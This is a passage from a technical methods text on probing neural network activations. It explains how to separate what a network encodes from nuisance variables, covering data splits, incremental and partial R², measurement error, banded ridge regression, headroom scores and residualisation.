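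A third possibility is that the nuisance variable is a consequence of the target:

$$\text{kind of reasoning} \rightarrow \textbf{length of the answer}$$

If deduction takes more words than other reasoning, the length of an answer partly reflects whether the model used deduction. Controlling for length then removes part of the target along with any nuisance variation. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for variables that come after the cause when estimating its effect. In probing, it seems reasonable to report the score both with and without such a control.

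Filtering the data can also create a nuisance correlation that wasn't there before. Many researchers keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose half of the questions are easy, half concern facts that the model saw in training, and the two properties are independent. The model is right if either holds:

$$\text{easy question} \rightarrow \textbf{correct answer} \leftarrow \text{fact seen in training}$$

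In the full set, difficulty is unrelated to whether the model saw the fact. Among the questions it answered correctly, all of the hard ones and half of the easy ones concern facts it saw. In this subset, a probe that reads only difficulty predicts "seen in training" with an AUROC of 0.75. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, describes the same effect in hospital patients. If either of two independent diseases is enough to get someone admitted, the diseases become negatively correlated among the people in hospital.

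### Controlling away the target

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of over-control, in which a control removes the target itself. The researchers tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They used 250 questions of each kind, but each kind came from its own benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 classified the questions perfectly. They then predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation.

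The test would almost certainly have given the same result even if the network represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. The benchmark and the label coincide exactly, so subtracting the activations predicted from the benchmark gives all three kinds of question the same average activations. (Ridge regression, which they used, leaves a slight difference.) A linear classifier trained by logistic regression relies on differences between these averages. If they are all equal, the gradient of its loss is zero when every weight is zero, and because the loss is convex, the classifier can't do better than guessing.

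Sahoo and colleagues are right that the original score of 100 percent isn't evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning, since the same probe identifies the benchmark equally well. But the residual score isn't evidence against such representations either. With only one benchmark per kind of reasoning, no analysis of these activations can show whether the probe detects the reasoning or the benchmark. That would require several benchmarks for each kind, or one benchmark that contains all three kinds.

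### Latent causal probing in a grid world

In a synthetic environment, the researcher knows the causal diagram exactly and can build the control from it. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text gives the grid before and after the program runs, followed by six to ten actions such as "move" or "turn right". The states in between never appear in the text:

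$$s_0 \xrightarrow{p_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{p_2} s_2 \rightarrow \cdots \xrightarrow{p_n} s_n$$

For each intermediate state $s_i$, the targets are the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock. The final grid results from these states and could reveal them, but Jin and Rinard replaced it with a second copy of the initial grid in the probing data.

The target depends on the actions $p_i$, so they have to stay in the input. A powerful probe could therefore read the actions from the activations and run the program itself. To measure how much a probe does this, Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of "turn right", "turn left" and "move", then fitted a second probe to the same activations to predict where the robot would be under the swapped rules. Those rules are just as easy for a probe to learn, but the network never trained on them. Jin and Rinard attribute the difference in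 accuracy between the two probes to the network.

The subtraction has a short justification. Let $M$ be the true rules and $M'$ the swapped ones, and let $a(X, Y)$ be the accuracy when the network trains under rules $X$ and the probe is fitted and tested under rules $Y$. The quantity of interest is $a(M,M) - a(M',M)$, the accuracy that would disappear if the network had trained in the wrong world. Measuring it directly means training a second network. But if $a(M,M') \ge a(M',M)$, then

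$$a(M,M) - a(M',M) \ge a(M,M) - a(M,M'),$$

and the right-hand side needs only a second probe. If it is positive, so is the effect of training. Jin and Rinard also require $a(M',M') \ge a(M,M)$, which gives the same guarantee with the two worlds exchanged. They argue that both conditions hold because swapping the meanings only relabels the actions.

They applied this both to states after six to ten actions, which had appeared in training as final grids of other programs, and to states after one to five or eleven to fifteen actions, which had not.

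| States | Raw accuracy | Accuracy credited to the network |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 actions | 48 to 51% | 12 to 15% |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 52 to 58% | 4 to 7% |

Each range runs from the result for a probe with one hidden layer to the result for a probe with two. The raw scores suggest that the network encodes more information about the states it was never shown than about those it was, but applying the control reverses that order. A probe can probably compute the first few states easily by itself, since they depend on only a few actions.

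The method is hard to use on ordinary text, because the researcher must know how the text would differ if the world had different rules. For some targets, asking this barely makes sense. Jin and Rinard, for example, ask what the data would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb.

### Splitting by place

A held-out score is less reliable when test examples are close to training examples, because nearby places tend to have similar values. This is called spatial autocorrelation. In WorldTensor, it extends to about 2,580 km for temperature and 300 km for economic output. Suppose the correlation between two points decays exponentially and falls to 0.05 at these distances. At 50 km, it would be 0.94 for temperature and 0.61 for economic output. The value at a single training point 50 km away would then predict 89 percent of the variance in temperature and 37 percent in economic output.

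A random split gives almost every test point such a neighbour. If the activations encode a point's location, as they did for the solar farms, a probe can score well by predicting values similar to those of nearby training points. Researchers usually prevent this by dividing the map into blocks and putting each block entirely in the training set or the test set. Gursoy does this with map tiles. But points on either side of a boundary are still close together, so researchers also have to drop the training points within some distance of the test block.

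Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, measured how much this buffer matters. They classified 4,825 forest parcels in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains as old-growth or not, using boosted decision trees instead of linear probes. All the models received six terrain and access variables, such as elevation and distance to roads. To these they added Tessera embeddings, AlphaEarth embeddings or conventional features from the Sentinel satellites. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.21 for one without skill on these data. The folds were already spatial blocks before they added a 10 km buffer.

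| Measure | Blocks only | Blocks and 10 km buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Score with Tessera | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Tessera's lead over Sentinel features | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| Tessera's lead over AlphaEarth | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |
| Gain from satellite data over terrain and access | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. With the buffer, Tessera's lead is no longer distinguishable from zero, although the intervals are also consistent with a lead as large as before. The gain from satellite data hardly changes, so the data evidently contain information about old forests besides their location.

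Ratsakatika and colleagues chose their buffer in a way worth copying. They tried distances from 0 to 30 km and found that scores stopped falling at 8 to 10 km. A model given only coordinates had no predictive skill left at about 9 km. The models' errors were correlated over 4.5 to 6.5 km, so a 10 km buffer was wide enough for that too. A buffer also shrinks the training set, which could lower the score by itself, so they tested the effect of removing the same number of parcels at random. Losing half of the data this way lowered the score by less than 0.04.

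They used the model without a buffer to draw their final map of the area, because the unlabelled parcels lay among labelled ones and copying from neighbours was legitimate. But when a researcher tests what a network represents, copying from neighbours is the shortcut to exclude. For a language model's map of place names, the equivalent of a buffer is holding out whole countries or regions.

However, holding out a large region can make the test too severe. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues held out each country in turn, the errors for Romania ranged from 884 to 2,224 km. The data included only two farms in Romania, which lies far east of the countries that supplied most of the training data, so the probes had to extrapolate. A low score may therefore reflect the distance as much as information missing from the activations.

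### Splitting by episode, item and dataset

The same leak occurs across time. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed world models that encode one video frame at a time. A single sharp frame shows where an object is but not how fast it moves, so in general its velocity shouldn't be decodable. Yet when they split the data by frame, a probe reached an R² of about 0.86 for velocity, because adjacent frames, which look almost the same and have almost the same velocity, ended up in both the training and test sets. When they assigned each whole episode to one set, velocity probes on four benchmarks scored slightly below zero, while position probes still reached 0.94 to 0.98.

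Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also split by episode, with 80 percent for training. *LeHami* (2026), a study of world models for pendulums, does the same and ensures that every combination of rod length and mass contributes equally to each part. This gives a fair average over pendulums like those in the training set. To test whether a probe works on a new pendulum, the researcher would have to hold out all episodes with one rod length. When clips are cut from longer videos, all clips from the same video need to stay in the same part.

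In text, the unit to split by is whatever the examples share. Klein keeps a review and all its edited versions on the same side of the split. Questions that share a template or a passage also need to stay together. The strictest split holds out a whole dataset or task. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed language models for how well a learner writes in a foreign language. The probes lost accuracy on collections of texts they had not trained on, apparently because they had relied on the language and the topic.

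Separate datasets can still be similar in ways that affect a probe's accuracy. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on each of 40 sets of sentences and tested them across the sets. Accuracy was correlated with how similar two sets were in sentence length and vocabulary. The paper concludes that this similarity affects the scores but doesn't account for the probes' success. Reporting similarity measures alongside transfer accuracy lets readers judge how much the similarity matters.

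The chosen unit has to stay intact throughout the analysis. If researchers hold out whole episodes for the final test but choose the ridge penalty by cross-validation over single frames, frames from the same episode will fall in both the fitting and validation folds, and this leak will favour a penalty that is too weak. Researchers also need to keep the unit intact when they calculate confidence intervals. The 284 solar farms form 40,186 pairs, and treating those pairs as independent would make the intervals far too narrow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead resampled whole spatial blocks.

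## Measuring what the activations add to the nuisance variables

After choosing the claim to test, the nuisance variables and the train-test split, a researcher can make the core measurement with three regressions. One predicts the target from the nuisance variables, one from the activations, and one from both. All three use the same training and test examples.

Some researchers skip this step and test whether the nuisance variable differs between groups. For example, someone probing for true and false statements might find no significant difference in length between the two groups, and then ignore length. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, explain why this check fails. A significance test draws a conclusion about the population the statements came from, but a confound depends on the statements in the study. With only 20 statements per group,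 a t-test would also miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. In issues of *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013, Sassenhagen and Alday found 86 articles that reported known properties of their stimuli or subjects, and 47 of these treated a non-significant test as evidence of a match. They recommend putting the nuisance variable into the regression instead, provided that the researcher can measure it reliably.

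### The formulas

Write $R^2_N$ for the held-out score from the nuisance variables alone, which is the floor. Let $R^2_H$ be the score from the activations alone ($H$ stands for the hidden layer), $R^2_{N,H}$ the score from both together, and $R^2_I$ the ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. Then

$$\text{incremental } R^2 = R^2_{N,H} - R^2_N$$

$$\text{partial } R^2 = \frac{R^2_{N,H} - R^2_N}{1 - R^2_N}$$

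$$\text{headroom score} = \frac{R^2_H - R^2_N}{R^2_I - R^2_N}$$

Each formula answers a different question:

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Incremental R² | How much of the target's total variance do the activations add to what the nuisance variables predict? |
| Partial R² | How much of the variance that the nuisance variables leave unexplained do the activations predict? |
| Headroom score | How far do the activations, used alone, get from the floor to the ceiling? |

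Statisticians also call incremental R² the squared semi-partial correlation, which is easy to confuse with partial R². Partial R² is never smaller than a positive incremental R², and it can be many times larger when the nuisance variables alone give a high R².

Partial R² has a convenient property on held-out data. Since $1 - R^2_N$ is the floor predictor's squared error divided by the error from predicting the mean, the error from predicting the mean cancels:

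$$\text{partial } R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with nuisance variables and activations}}{\text{squared error with nuisance variables alone}}$$

This is an ordinary held-out R² with the floor predictor in place of the mean, so it doesn't matter whether the software takes the mean from the training set or the test set.

### Three networks

Let the target $T$ and a nuisance variable $N$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The target is then

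$$T = 0.9N + \sqrt{0.19}\,E,$$

where $E$ is uncorrelated with $N$ and also has variance 1. The floor is 0.9², or 0.81, and the nuisance variable leaves 0.19 of the variance unexplained. Suppose that $E$ is the sum of two independent parts of equal size, and that the full input reveals both, so that the ceiling is 1.

Network A encodes only $N$. Network B encodes $N$ and one of the two parts of $E$. Network C encodes all of $E$ but nothing about $N$.

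| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations alone | 0.81 | 0.905 | 0.19 |
| Activations and nuisance | 0.81 | 0.905 | 1.00 |
| Incremental R² | 0 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Partial R² | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Headroom score | 0 | 0.50 | −3.26 |

The raw scores of A and B are both high and fairly close, but A encodes none of the variance that the nuisance variable leaves unexplained, while B encodes half of it (0.095 out of 0.19). An increment that is small in absolute terms can therefore be a large share of what was left to explain.

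If the input contains no information about the second part of $E$, the ceiling falls to 0.905. B's headroom score then rises to 1, because no network could do better with that input. B's partial R² stays at 0.50, because partial R² also counts variance that nothing in the input could predict.

### Why the predictors have to be joined

Network C's activations contain all the information about the target that the nuisance variable lacks, so together they predict the target perfectly. A researcher who compared separate probes might instead conclude that the activations add nothing, because their raw score of 0.19 is far below the floor of 0.81.

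*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) describes this problem for parts of speech. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so word identity alone predicts it well. If a layer encoded only the exceptions, such as "run" used as a noun, a probe on that layer would score worse than a probe on word identity, even though the layer would add information that word identity lacks. The paper fits one probe to the baseline, here word identity, and another to the baseline joined with the activations, then subtracts the first score from the second. This way, the activations aren't penalized for omitting information the baseline already contains.

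They applied this to ELMo and measured the gain over its word embeddings, which ignore context, in bits of information:

| Property | Separate probes, layer 1 | Separate probes, layer 2 | Joined, layer 1 | Joined, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Using joined predictors removes half of the apparent loss of part-of-speech information between the two layers. The second layer had mostly dropped information that was already in the embeddings. RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its embeddings, also keeps part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack into deeper layers than separate probes suggest. The method made almost no difference for sentiment, so the problem doesn't arise with every target.

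Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection from Pimentel and colleagues that activations can't contain more information than the input. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but only the plain text is useful to a linear classifier. They therefore measure the information that a given class of predictors can use, which computation can increase. Garg shows that if a probe for a numerical target predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, its log-loss equals its squared error plus a constant. Dividing the usable information that the activations add by the variance of the target then gives the incremental R².

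Researchers who predict brain activity from language models use the same subtraction. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) calculates the "unique variance" of a set of features as the R² of the full model minus the R² of the model without that set, and reports a shared portion of about 22 percent. Incremental R² attributes all of the shared variance to the nuisance variables, so it is a conservative measure of what the network encodes. It also can't distinguish a network that computed the shared part itself from one that copied it from a nuisance variable.

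### Measurement error in the nuisance variable

Joining the predictors doesn't help if the researcher has measured the nuisance variable badly. Suppose that the researcher records $N$ with some random error, and that 80 percent of the recorded variable's variance comes from the true $N$. Statisticians call this share the reliability. The recorded variable then predicts only

$$0.81 \times 0.8 = 0.648$$

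of the variance in $T$. Network A encodes $N$ exactly, so adding its activations brings the score back to 0.81. It appears to add 0.162, with a partial R² of 0.46, although it encodes nothing except the nuisance variable. In effect, the activations are a better measurement of $N$ than the researcher's own.

This can easily happen in a probing study. For example, if the nuisance variable is question difficulty and the researcher estimates it from whether ten other models answered correctly, the network could well encode difficulty more precisely than the estimate does. The risk is much lower with country labels and token counts.

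Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same error with ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which rise together because both depend on temperature. They simulated 120 summer days and controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, instead of the recorded temperature. Ice-cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92 percent of 10,000 simulations. A larger sample makes this worse because it gives the test more power to detect any association, including a false one. With 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate was 25 percent instead of 5 percent.

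They also found that the false positive rate was highest at moderate reliability, which would suggest that a very poor control is safer than a middling one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to the assumption that the predictor and the control are equally unreliable. When only the control contains error, its false partial R² falls steadily as reliability rises. Probing is closer to this second case, since the researcher records the activations exactly, and any noise in how the network encodes $N$ doesn't depend on how well the researcher measures it. For network A and a reliability of $r$, the false partial R² is

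$$\frac{0.81(1-r)}{1-0.81r},$$

which gives 0.68 at a reliability of 0.5 and still 0.18 at 0.95.

If the researcher has several measurements of the nuisance variable, a structural equation model can estimate the error and correct for it. With a single measurement, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes. With one nuisance variable, random error and a linear relationship, simple arithmetic is enough. The true floor is the observed floor divided by the reliability, so the nuisance variable can explain the whole joint score only if

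$$r \le \frac{R^2_N}{R^2_{N,H}}.$$

For network A, the right-hand side is 0.648/0.81, or 0.80, so a reliability of 0.80 explains the entire gain. For network B, which has a joint score of 0.905, it is 0.72. If the researcher knows that the reliability is 0.80, B must encode something more, and the corrected increment is 0.095.

### Other reasons the floor can be too low

A floor predictor that is too simple also creates false gains. Suppose the target is a city's average temperature and the nuisance variable is its latitude. Temperature falls towards both poles, so a straight-line fit on latitude explains almost none of the variation in temperature when the data set is balanced between the hemispheres. A network that encodes location but not temperature will probably have units that respond to distance from the equator, so its activations will appear to add a great deal. Using absolute latitude,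 or fitting a curve instead of a line, would remove most of the gain.

The same thing can happen with chemical composition. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used a linear model to predict a set of activations from composition, then subtracted the predictions. Boosted decision trees could still predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained, with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

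Garg reduces this risk by fitting several kinds of model to the nuisance variables: ridge regression, a small neural network and two versions of boosted trees. It picks the best model on one part of the data and scores it once on a separate part. If a nonlinear model wins, a linear regression on the raw nuisance variables and the activations is not a fair joint predictor, because it can't use the nuisance variables as well as the model that sets the floor. A practical solution is to add the winning model's prediction to the joint regression as one more column. For each training example, this prediction has to come from a model that wasn't trained on that example, or the joint regression will give the column too much weight.

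If activations from an untrained copy of the model (the random-network baseline) raise the score above the floor about as much as the trained model's activations do, the nuisance variables probably leave out some simple function of the input.

A floor can also be too low because the nuisance block has too many columns. *Excess Separability* shows this with simulated activations that encode nothing beyond the nuisance variables. As the nuisance block grew from 96 columns to 1,200, the accuracy of the classifier fitted to it fell from 0.652 to 0.570, because the classifier had to find the useful direction in a much larger space. A test that subtracted this accuracy from the activation probe's best accuracy produced false positives 3 percent of the time with 96 columns and 99 percent of the time with 1,200. Word counts can run to tens of thousands of columns, so a careful control for wording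 could make the activations seem to add more than a crude control would.

A researcher can check for this by refitting the floor on half of the training data. If the score drops a lot, it would probably rise further with more data, which would mean the current floor is too low. *Excess Separability* avoids the problem by comparing layers. With separate probes, the researcher subtracts the same floor from every layer's score, so the floor cancels in the difference between two layers. This comparison shows where in the network the target is easier to decode, but not how much the network adds.

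### A separate penalty for each block

Ridge regression can cause the opposite error. A typical joint regression has a few nuisance variables and thousands of activations. If they all share a single penalty, the activations largely determine its strength, and it then shrinks the nuisance variables far more than necessary.

Take the nuisance variable from the three-network example and join it with thousands of activations that have nothing to do with the target. Suppose cross-validation picks a penalty equal to the number of training examples. For a standardised column that is uncorrelated with the others, ridge regression then halves the weight, from 0.9 to 0.45. The share of variance that $N$ predicts falls from 0.81 to

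$$2(0.45)(0.9) - 0.45^2 \approx 0.61.$$

The activations now appear to lower the score by 0.20, even before any overfitting. If they contained useful information that raised the score by 0.15, the increment would still be negative.

Banded ridge regression solves this by giving each block its own penalty. With $X_N$ for the nuisance columns and $X_H$ for the activations, it minimises

$$\|T - X_N w_N - X_H w_H\|^2 + \lambda_N\|w_N\|^2 + \lambda_H\|w_H\|^2.$$

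Standard ridge software can fit a model with a separate penalty for each block. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026), a brain-imaging study, standardises each block, divides it by the square root of its penalty, puts the blocks side by side and runs ridge regression with a penalty of 1. When a column is divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, its weight must be $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times larger to make the same prediction, so the squared weight, which ridge regression penalises, is $\lambda$ times larger. The study tried 18 penalties for each block, from 0.1 to 10¹⁶, or 324 combinations for two blocks, and chose among them using data held back from the training set.

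A penalty as large as 10¹⁶ effectively removes a block, so the search can drop activations that don't help, but it won't always drop them when it should. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which gives sentence length and word position their own blocks, notes that a block may improve predictions on the validation data but worsen them on the test data. A slightly negative increment is therefore not unusual. Researchers should report it unchanged, because rounding negative results up to zero would bias the average over layers or random seeds upwards.

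### The ceiling, and a network under changed conditions

An increment may be small because the network computes little or because the nuisance variables left little to compute. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the ceiling, which is often hard to find. If the input determines the target completely, as a list of moves determines the position on a game board, the ceiling is 1. If the researcher generated the data, they may be able to calculate the ceiling exactly. Otherwise, they have to estimate it with the best predictor they can build from the full input, and the estimate will usually be too low.

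Garg could calculate both the floor and the ceiling exactly for the small transformers that combine the results of several studies. Their target depends on the sampling variances and on the hidden variance between studies, $\tau^2$. The floor is the target averaged over all possible values of $\tau^2$, given only the sampling variances. The ceiling is the same average, but with each value also weighted by how well it fits the reported estimates.

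Garg then tested the networks on noisier studies than those they had trained on. The median share of a study's variance that came from sampling error rose from 0.31 to 0.71. These are the results for the largest network:

| | Training conditions | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
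| Headroom score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The noisier studies contained less information about the target, so the best possible score fell. The probe's score fell by more than a third and the network's squared prediction error rose twelvefold, but the probe still recovered about 80 percent of the headroom, which suggests that the representation did not break down under the new conditions. For $\tau^2$ itself, the raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the headroom score went from 0.84 to 0.85.

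Incremental R² alone would have been misleading here. With linear probes throughout, it fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and incremental R² divided by headroom was 0.95 in both conditions.

That 0.95 is higher than the table's 0.78 for the same network mainly because it was calculated with a lower ceiling. The ceiling came from a linear model fitted to the full input, which reached only 0.63, while the exact ceiling is 0.82. Garg warns that underestimating either the floor or the ceiling inflates the headroom score. A claim that a network recovers 95 percent of the headroom therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which predictors set the ceiling.

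A steady headroom score doesn't show that the network performed well after the change. Under training conditions, its error was within 3 percent of that of an ideal estimator given $\tau^2$. On the noisier studies, it was about twice as large. Part of this was unavoidable, because $\tau^2$ can't be inferred as precisely from noisier data. The network may also have made poorer use of the information in its activations, which a probe can't detect.

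### Two ways to run out of headroom

Garg proves that headroom can disappear for two reasons. Let $O$ be the restricted information behind the floor, $X$ the rest of the input, and $Z$ a hidden variable that the network has to infer from $X$. The target is some function of $O$ and $Z$. The headroom $\Delta$ then satisfies

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{Var}(T) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[T \mid O, X] \,\big|\, O\big)\big].$$

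The right-hand side measures how much the best prediction of $T$ changes as $X$ varies while $O$ stays the same. If the prediction hardly changes, even a network that processes $X$ perfectly can't do much better than the floor.

This may be because the target barely depends on $Z$. If a change of one unit in $Z$ changes the target by at most $L$, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{E[L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

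With $O$ held fixed, the best prediction of $T$ can't vary more than $T$ itself, and the variance of $T$ is at most $L^2$ times the variance of $Z$. So when $Z$ varies little, the floor rises towards the ceiling. For example, if every country in a study of city latitudes is tiny, knowing where a city lies within its country adds almost nothing to knowing the country.

The other possibility is that $X$ reveals little about $Z$. If the target can change by at most $M$ over the whole range of $Z$, then

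$$\Delta \le \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{MI}(X;Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where MI is the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$, given $O$, in natural units. Here the ceiling falls towards the floor. This explains most of the change in the meta-analysis experiment, in which the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08.

If the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, the researcher needs another target or examples in which the hidden variable matters more. If the input hardly reveals the hidden variable, longer or cleaner inputs would help. In a simulation of gene counts, Garg varied the two factors separately and found that headroom stayed large only when the target depended strongly on the hidden variable and the data revealed it.

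### Similar shares from different raw scores

Garg applied the same method to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The data contain a count for each gene in each cell. Counts vary because cells differ and because the measurement samples only some of the molecules in each cell. The resulting sampling noise depends on the cell's sequencing depth. The target has the same form as in the meta-analysis, with sampling noise replacing the sampling variances and real variation between cells replacing $\tau^2$. The floor is computed from sequencing depth alone.

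The true variation in real cells is unknown, so Garg estimated it from a random half of the cells and used the estimate as the target. Garg gave the other half to scGPT and to the floor and ceiling predictors, because the ceiling predictor could otherwise have recomputed the target from the same counts.

| Data set | Floor | Ceiling | Probe on scGPT | Headroom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood cells, 10k | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
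| Several donors, 20k | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Breast tissue, 40k | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Lung tissue, 40k | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

scGPT's raw score is much higher on the first data set than on the second. Most of that difference comes from sequencing depth, which alone predicts the target with an R² of 0.60 in the first and 0.13 in the second. On both data sets, scGPT achieves a little over half of the possible improvement over sequencing depth alone.

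Garg concludes that scGPT encodes the real variation only partially, but the analysis may well understate how much scGPT encodes. The probes on scGPT received only the 64 strongest principal components of its activations, whereas the floor and ceiling predictors received all of their features, so the probes would have missed anything that scGPT encodes in weaker directions. The headroom score also uses the activations alone, so it falls if scGPT discards some information about sequencing depth, as it did for network C. This effect could be largest in the first data set, where depth is so predictive. Dividing incremental R² by the headroom would avoid this second problem. With unlimited data and the best possible predictors, that ratio is never smaller than the headroom score and never larger than 1.

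### Nested floors

Garg tried a series of nested floors on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Garg fine-tuned it to predict the gap between two electron energies in a molecule, then probed it for each energy separately. The first floor used only the molecule's atoms and charge. The next three added, in turn, its rough size and shape, its dipole moment, and a group of properties that included heat capacity. The full input also contained the distances between atoms.

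For the higher of the two energies, the probe scored 0.66 and the ceiling was 0.69. Over the four steps, the floor rose from 0.46 to 0.50 and the headroom score fell from 0.86 to 0.82. For the lower energy, the headroom score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. The choice of floor therefore has little effect on the conclusion that the activations reflect detailed geometry.

Adding information can lower the estimated floor, even though it can't lower the true one. For the higher energy, the estimate fell from 0.460 for the second floor to 0.457 for the third. A drop that small is only noise, but a larger one would suggest that the extra columns make the floor predictor less accurate.

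Garg also re-scored published probes of language models and of networks that play Othello against floors computed from the input alone.

### Intervals on the difference

The floor predictor and the joint predictor make many of the same mistakes, since both use the nuisance variables. Their separate confidence intervals can therefore overlap widely even when the difference between them is clear, so the researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference itself, usually from a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws test examples at random with replacement, scores both predictors on the same draw, subtracts the floor predictor's score from the joint predictor's, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. If the train-test split kept whole episodes or regions together, the researcher draws whole episodes or regions instead of single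 examples.

This interval treats the fitted predictors as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training them on other data. In one set of simulations, *Excess Separability* found that a test based on this kind of bootstrap rejected a true null hypothesis up to 8.7 percent of the time, against a nominal rate of 5 percent. A permutation test that refitted the probe each time rejected it in at most 2.5 percent of cases. Researchers can capture some of the missing variation by repeating the whole analysis over several splits into training and test data. They should make each split before drawing the bootstrap sample, because otherwise copies of the same example would end up in both the training and test data.

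Uncertainty in the baseline can change whether a result is significant. *Excess Separability* tested whether a language model had seen a benchmark during training, and corrected its score with a baseline estimated from other text. One test gave a p-value of 0.0075. Across different random splits, the baseline estimate varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the test's null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

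Headroom scores need even more care because they divide by an estimated quantity. If the headroom is 0.05, raising the probe's score by 0.01 raises the headroom score by 0.20, and an error of 0.02 in the floor can change it by more. Researchers should therefore recompute the floor, and the ceiling if it is an estimate, in every bootstrap sample. When the headroom is very small, Garg compares the raw score with the floor instead. Garg also omits the headroom score when the estimated floor is well below zero, since that means the floor predictor learned something from the training data that doesn't hold in the test data.

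## Removing the nuisance variable from the activations, and how this misleads

Instead of giving the nuisance variable to the probe as an extra predictor, a researcher can subtract it and probe what remains. The usual method is residualisation, in which the researcher regresses every activation on the nuisance variables and keeps the residuals:

$$\hat B = (N^\top N)^{-1}N^\top H, \qquad \tilde H = H - N\hat B$$

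Here $H$ has one row per example and one column per activation, and $N$ contains the nuisance variables and a column of ones. Applying the same subtraction to the target gives $\tilde T$. A researcher can residualise the activations, the target or both, and can fit the subtraction on the whole data set or only on the training examples. These choices can change the score a great deal, and *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, a brain-imaging study, compares versions of all of them.

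### When subtracting equals multiple regression

According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, residualising both sides gives the activations the same weights as a multiple regression that includes the nuisance variables. To see why, write the multiple regression as

$$T = Na + Hb + e,$$

where least squares makes the errors $e$ uncorrelated with both $N$ and $H$. Now subtract from every term the part that $N$ predicts. $Na$ disappears, and $e$ stays as it is because $N$ predicts none of it, which leaves

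$$\tilde T = \tilde H b + e.$$

Since $\tilde H$ is a linear combination of $H$ and $N$, the errors are also uncorrelated with $\tilde H$, so $b$ is also the least-squares solution of this smaller regression. The R² of this regression is the partial R². Residualising only the activations gives the same weights, but the denominator of R² is then the full variance of the target, so the score is the incremental R². Residualising only the target generally gives neither the partial nor the incremental R².

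The earlier example, $T = 0.9N + \sqrt{0.19}\,E$, shows how far apart the scores can be:

| What the activations contain | Residualise activations | Residualise target | Residualise both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $N$ and $E$, in separate activations | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One activation equal to $T$ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the network encodes the target perfectly. To predict $\tilde T$, the probe would have to compute $T - 0.9N$, but it has no access to $N$ when only the target is residualised.

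The theorem also holds for ridge regression if the penalty applies only to the activations' weights. If the researcher fits both subtractions on the training examples and applies them to the test examples, the held-out predictions also match. The equivalence does not hold for logistic regression or nonlinear probes.

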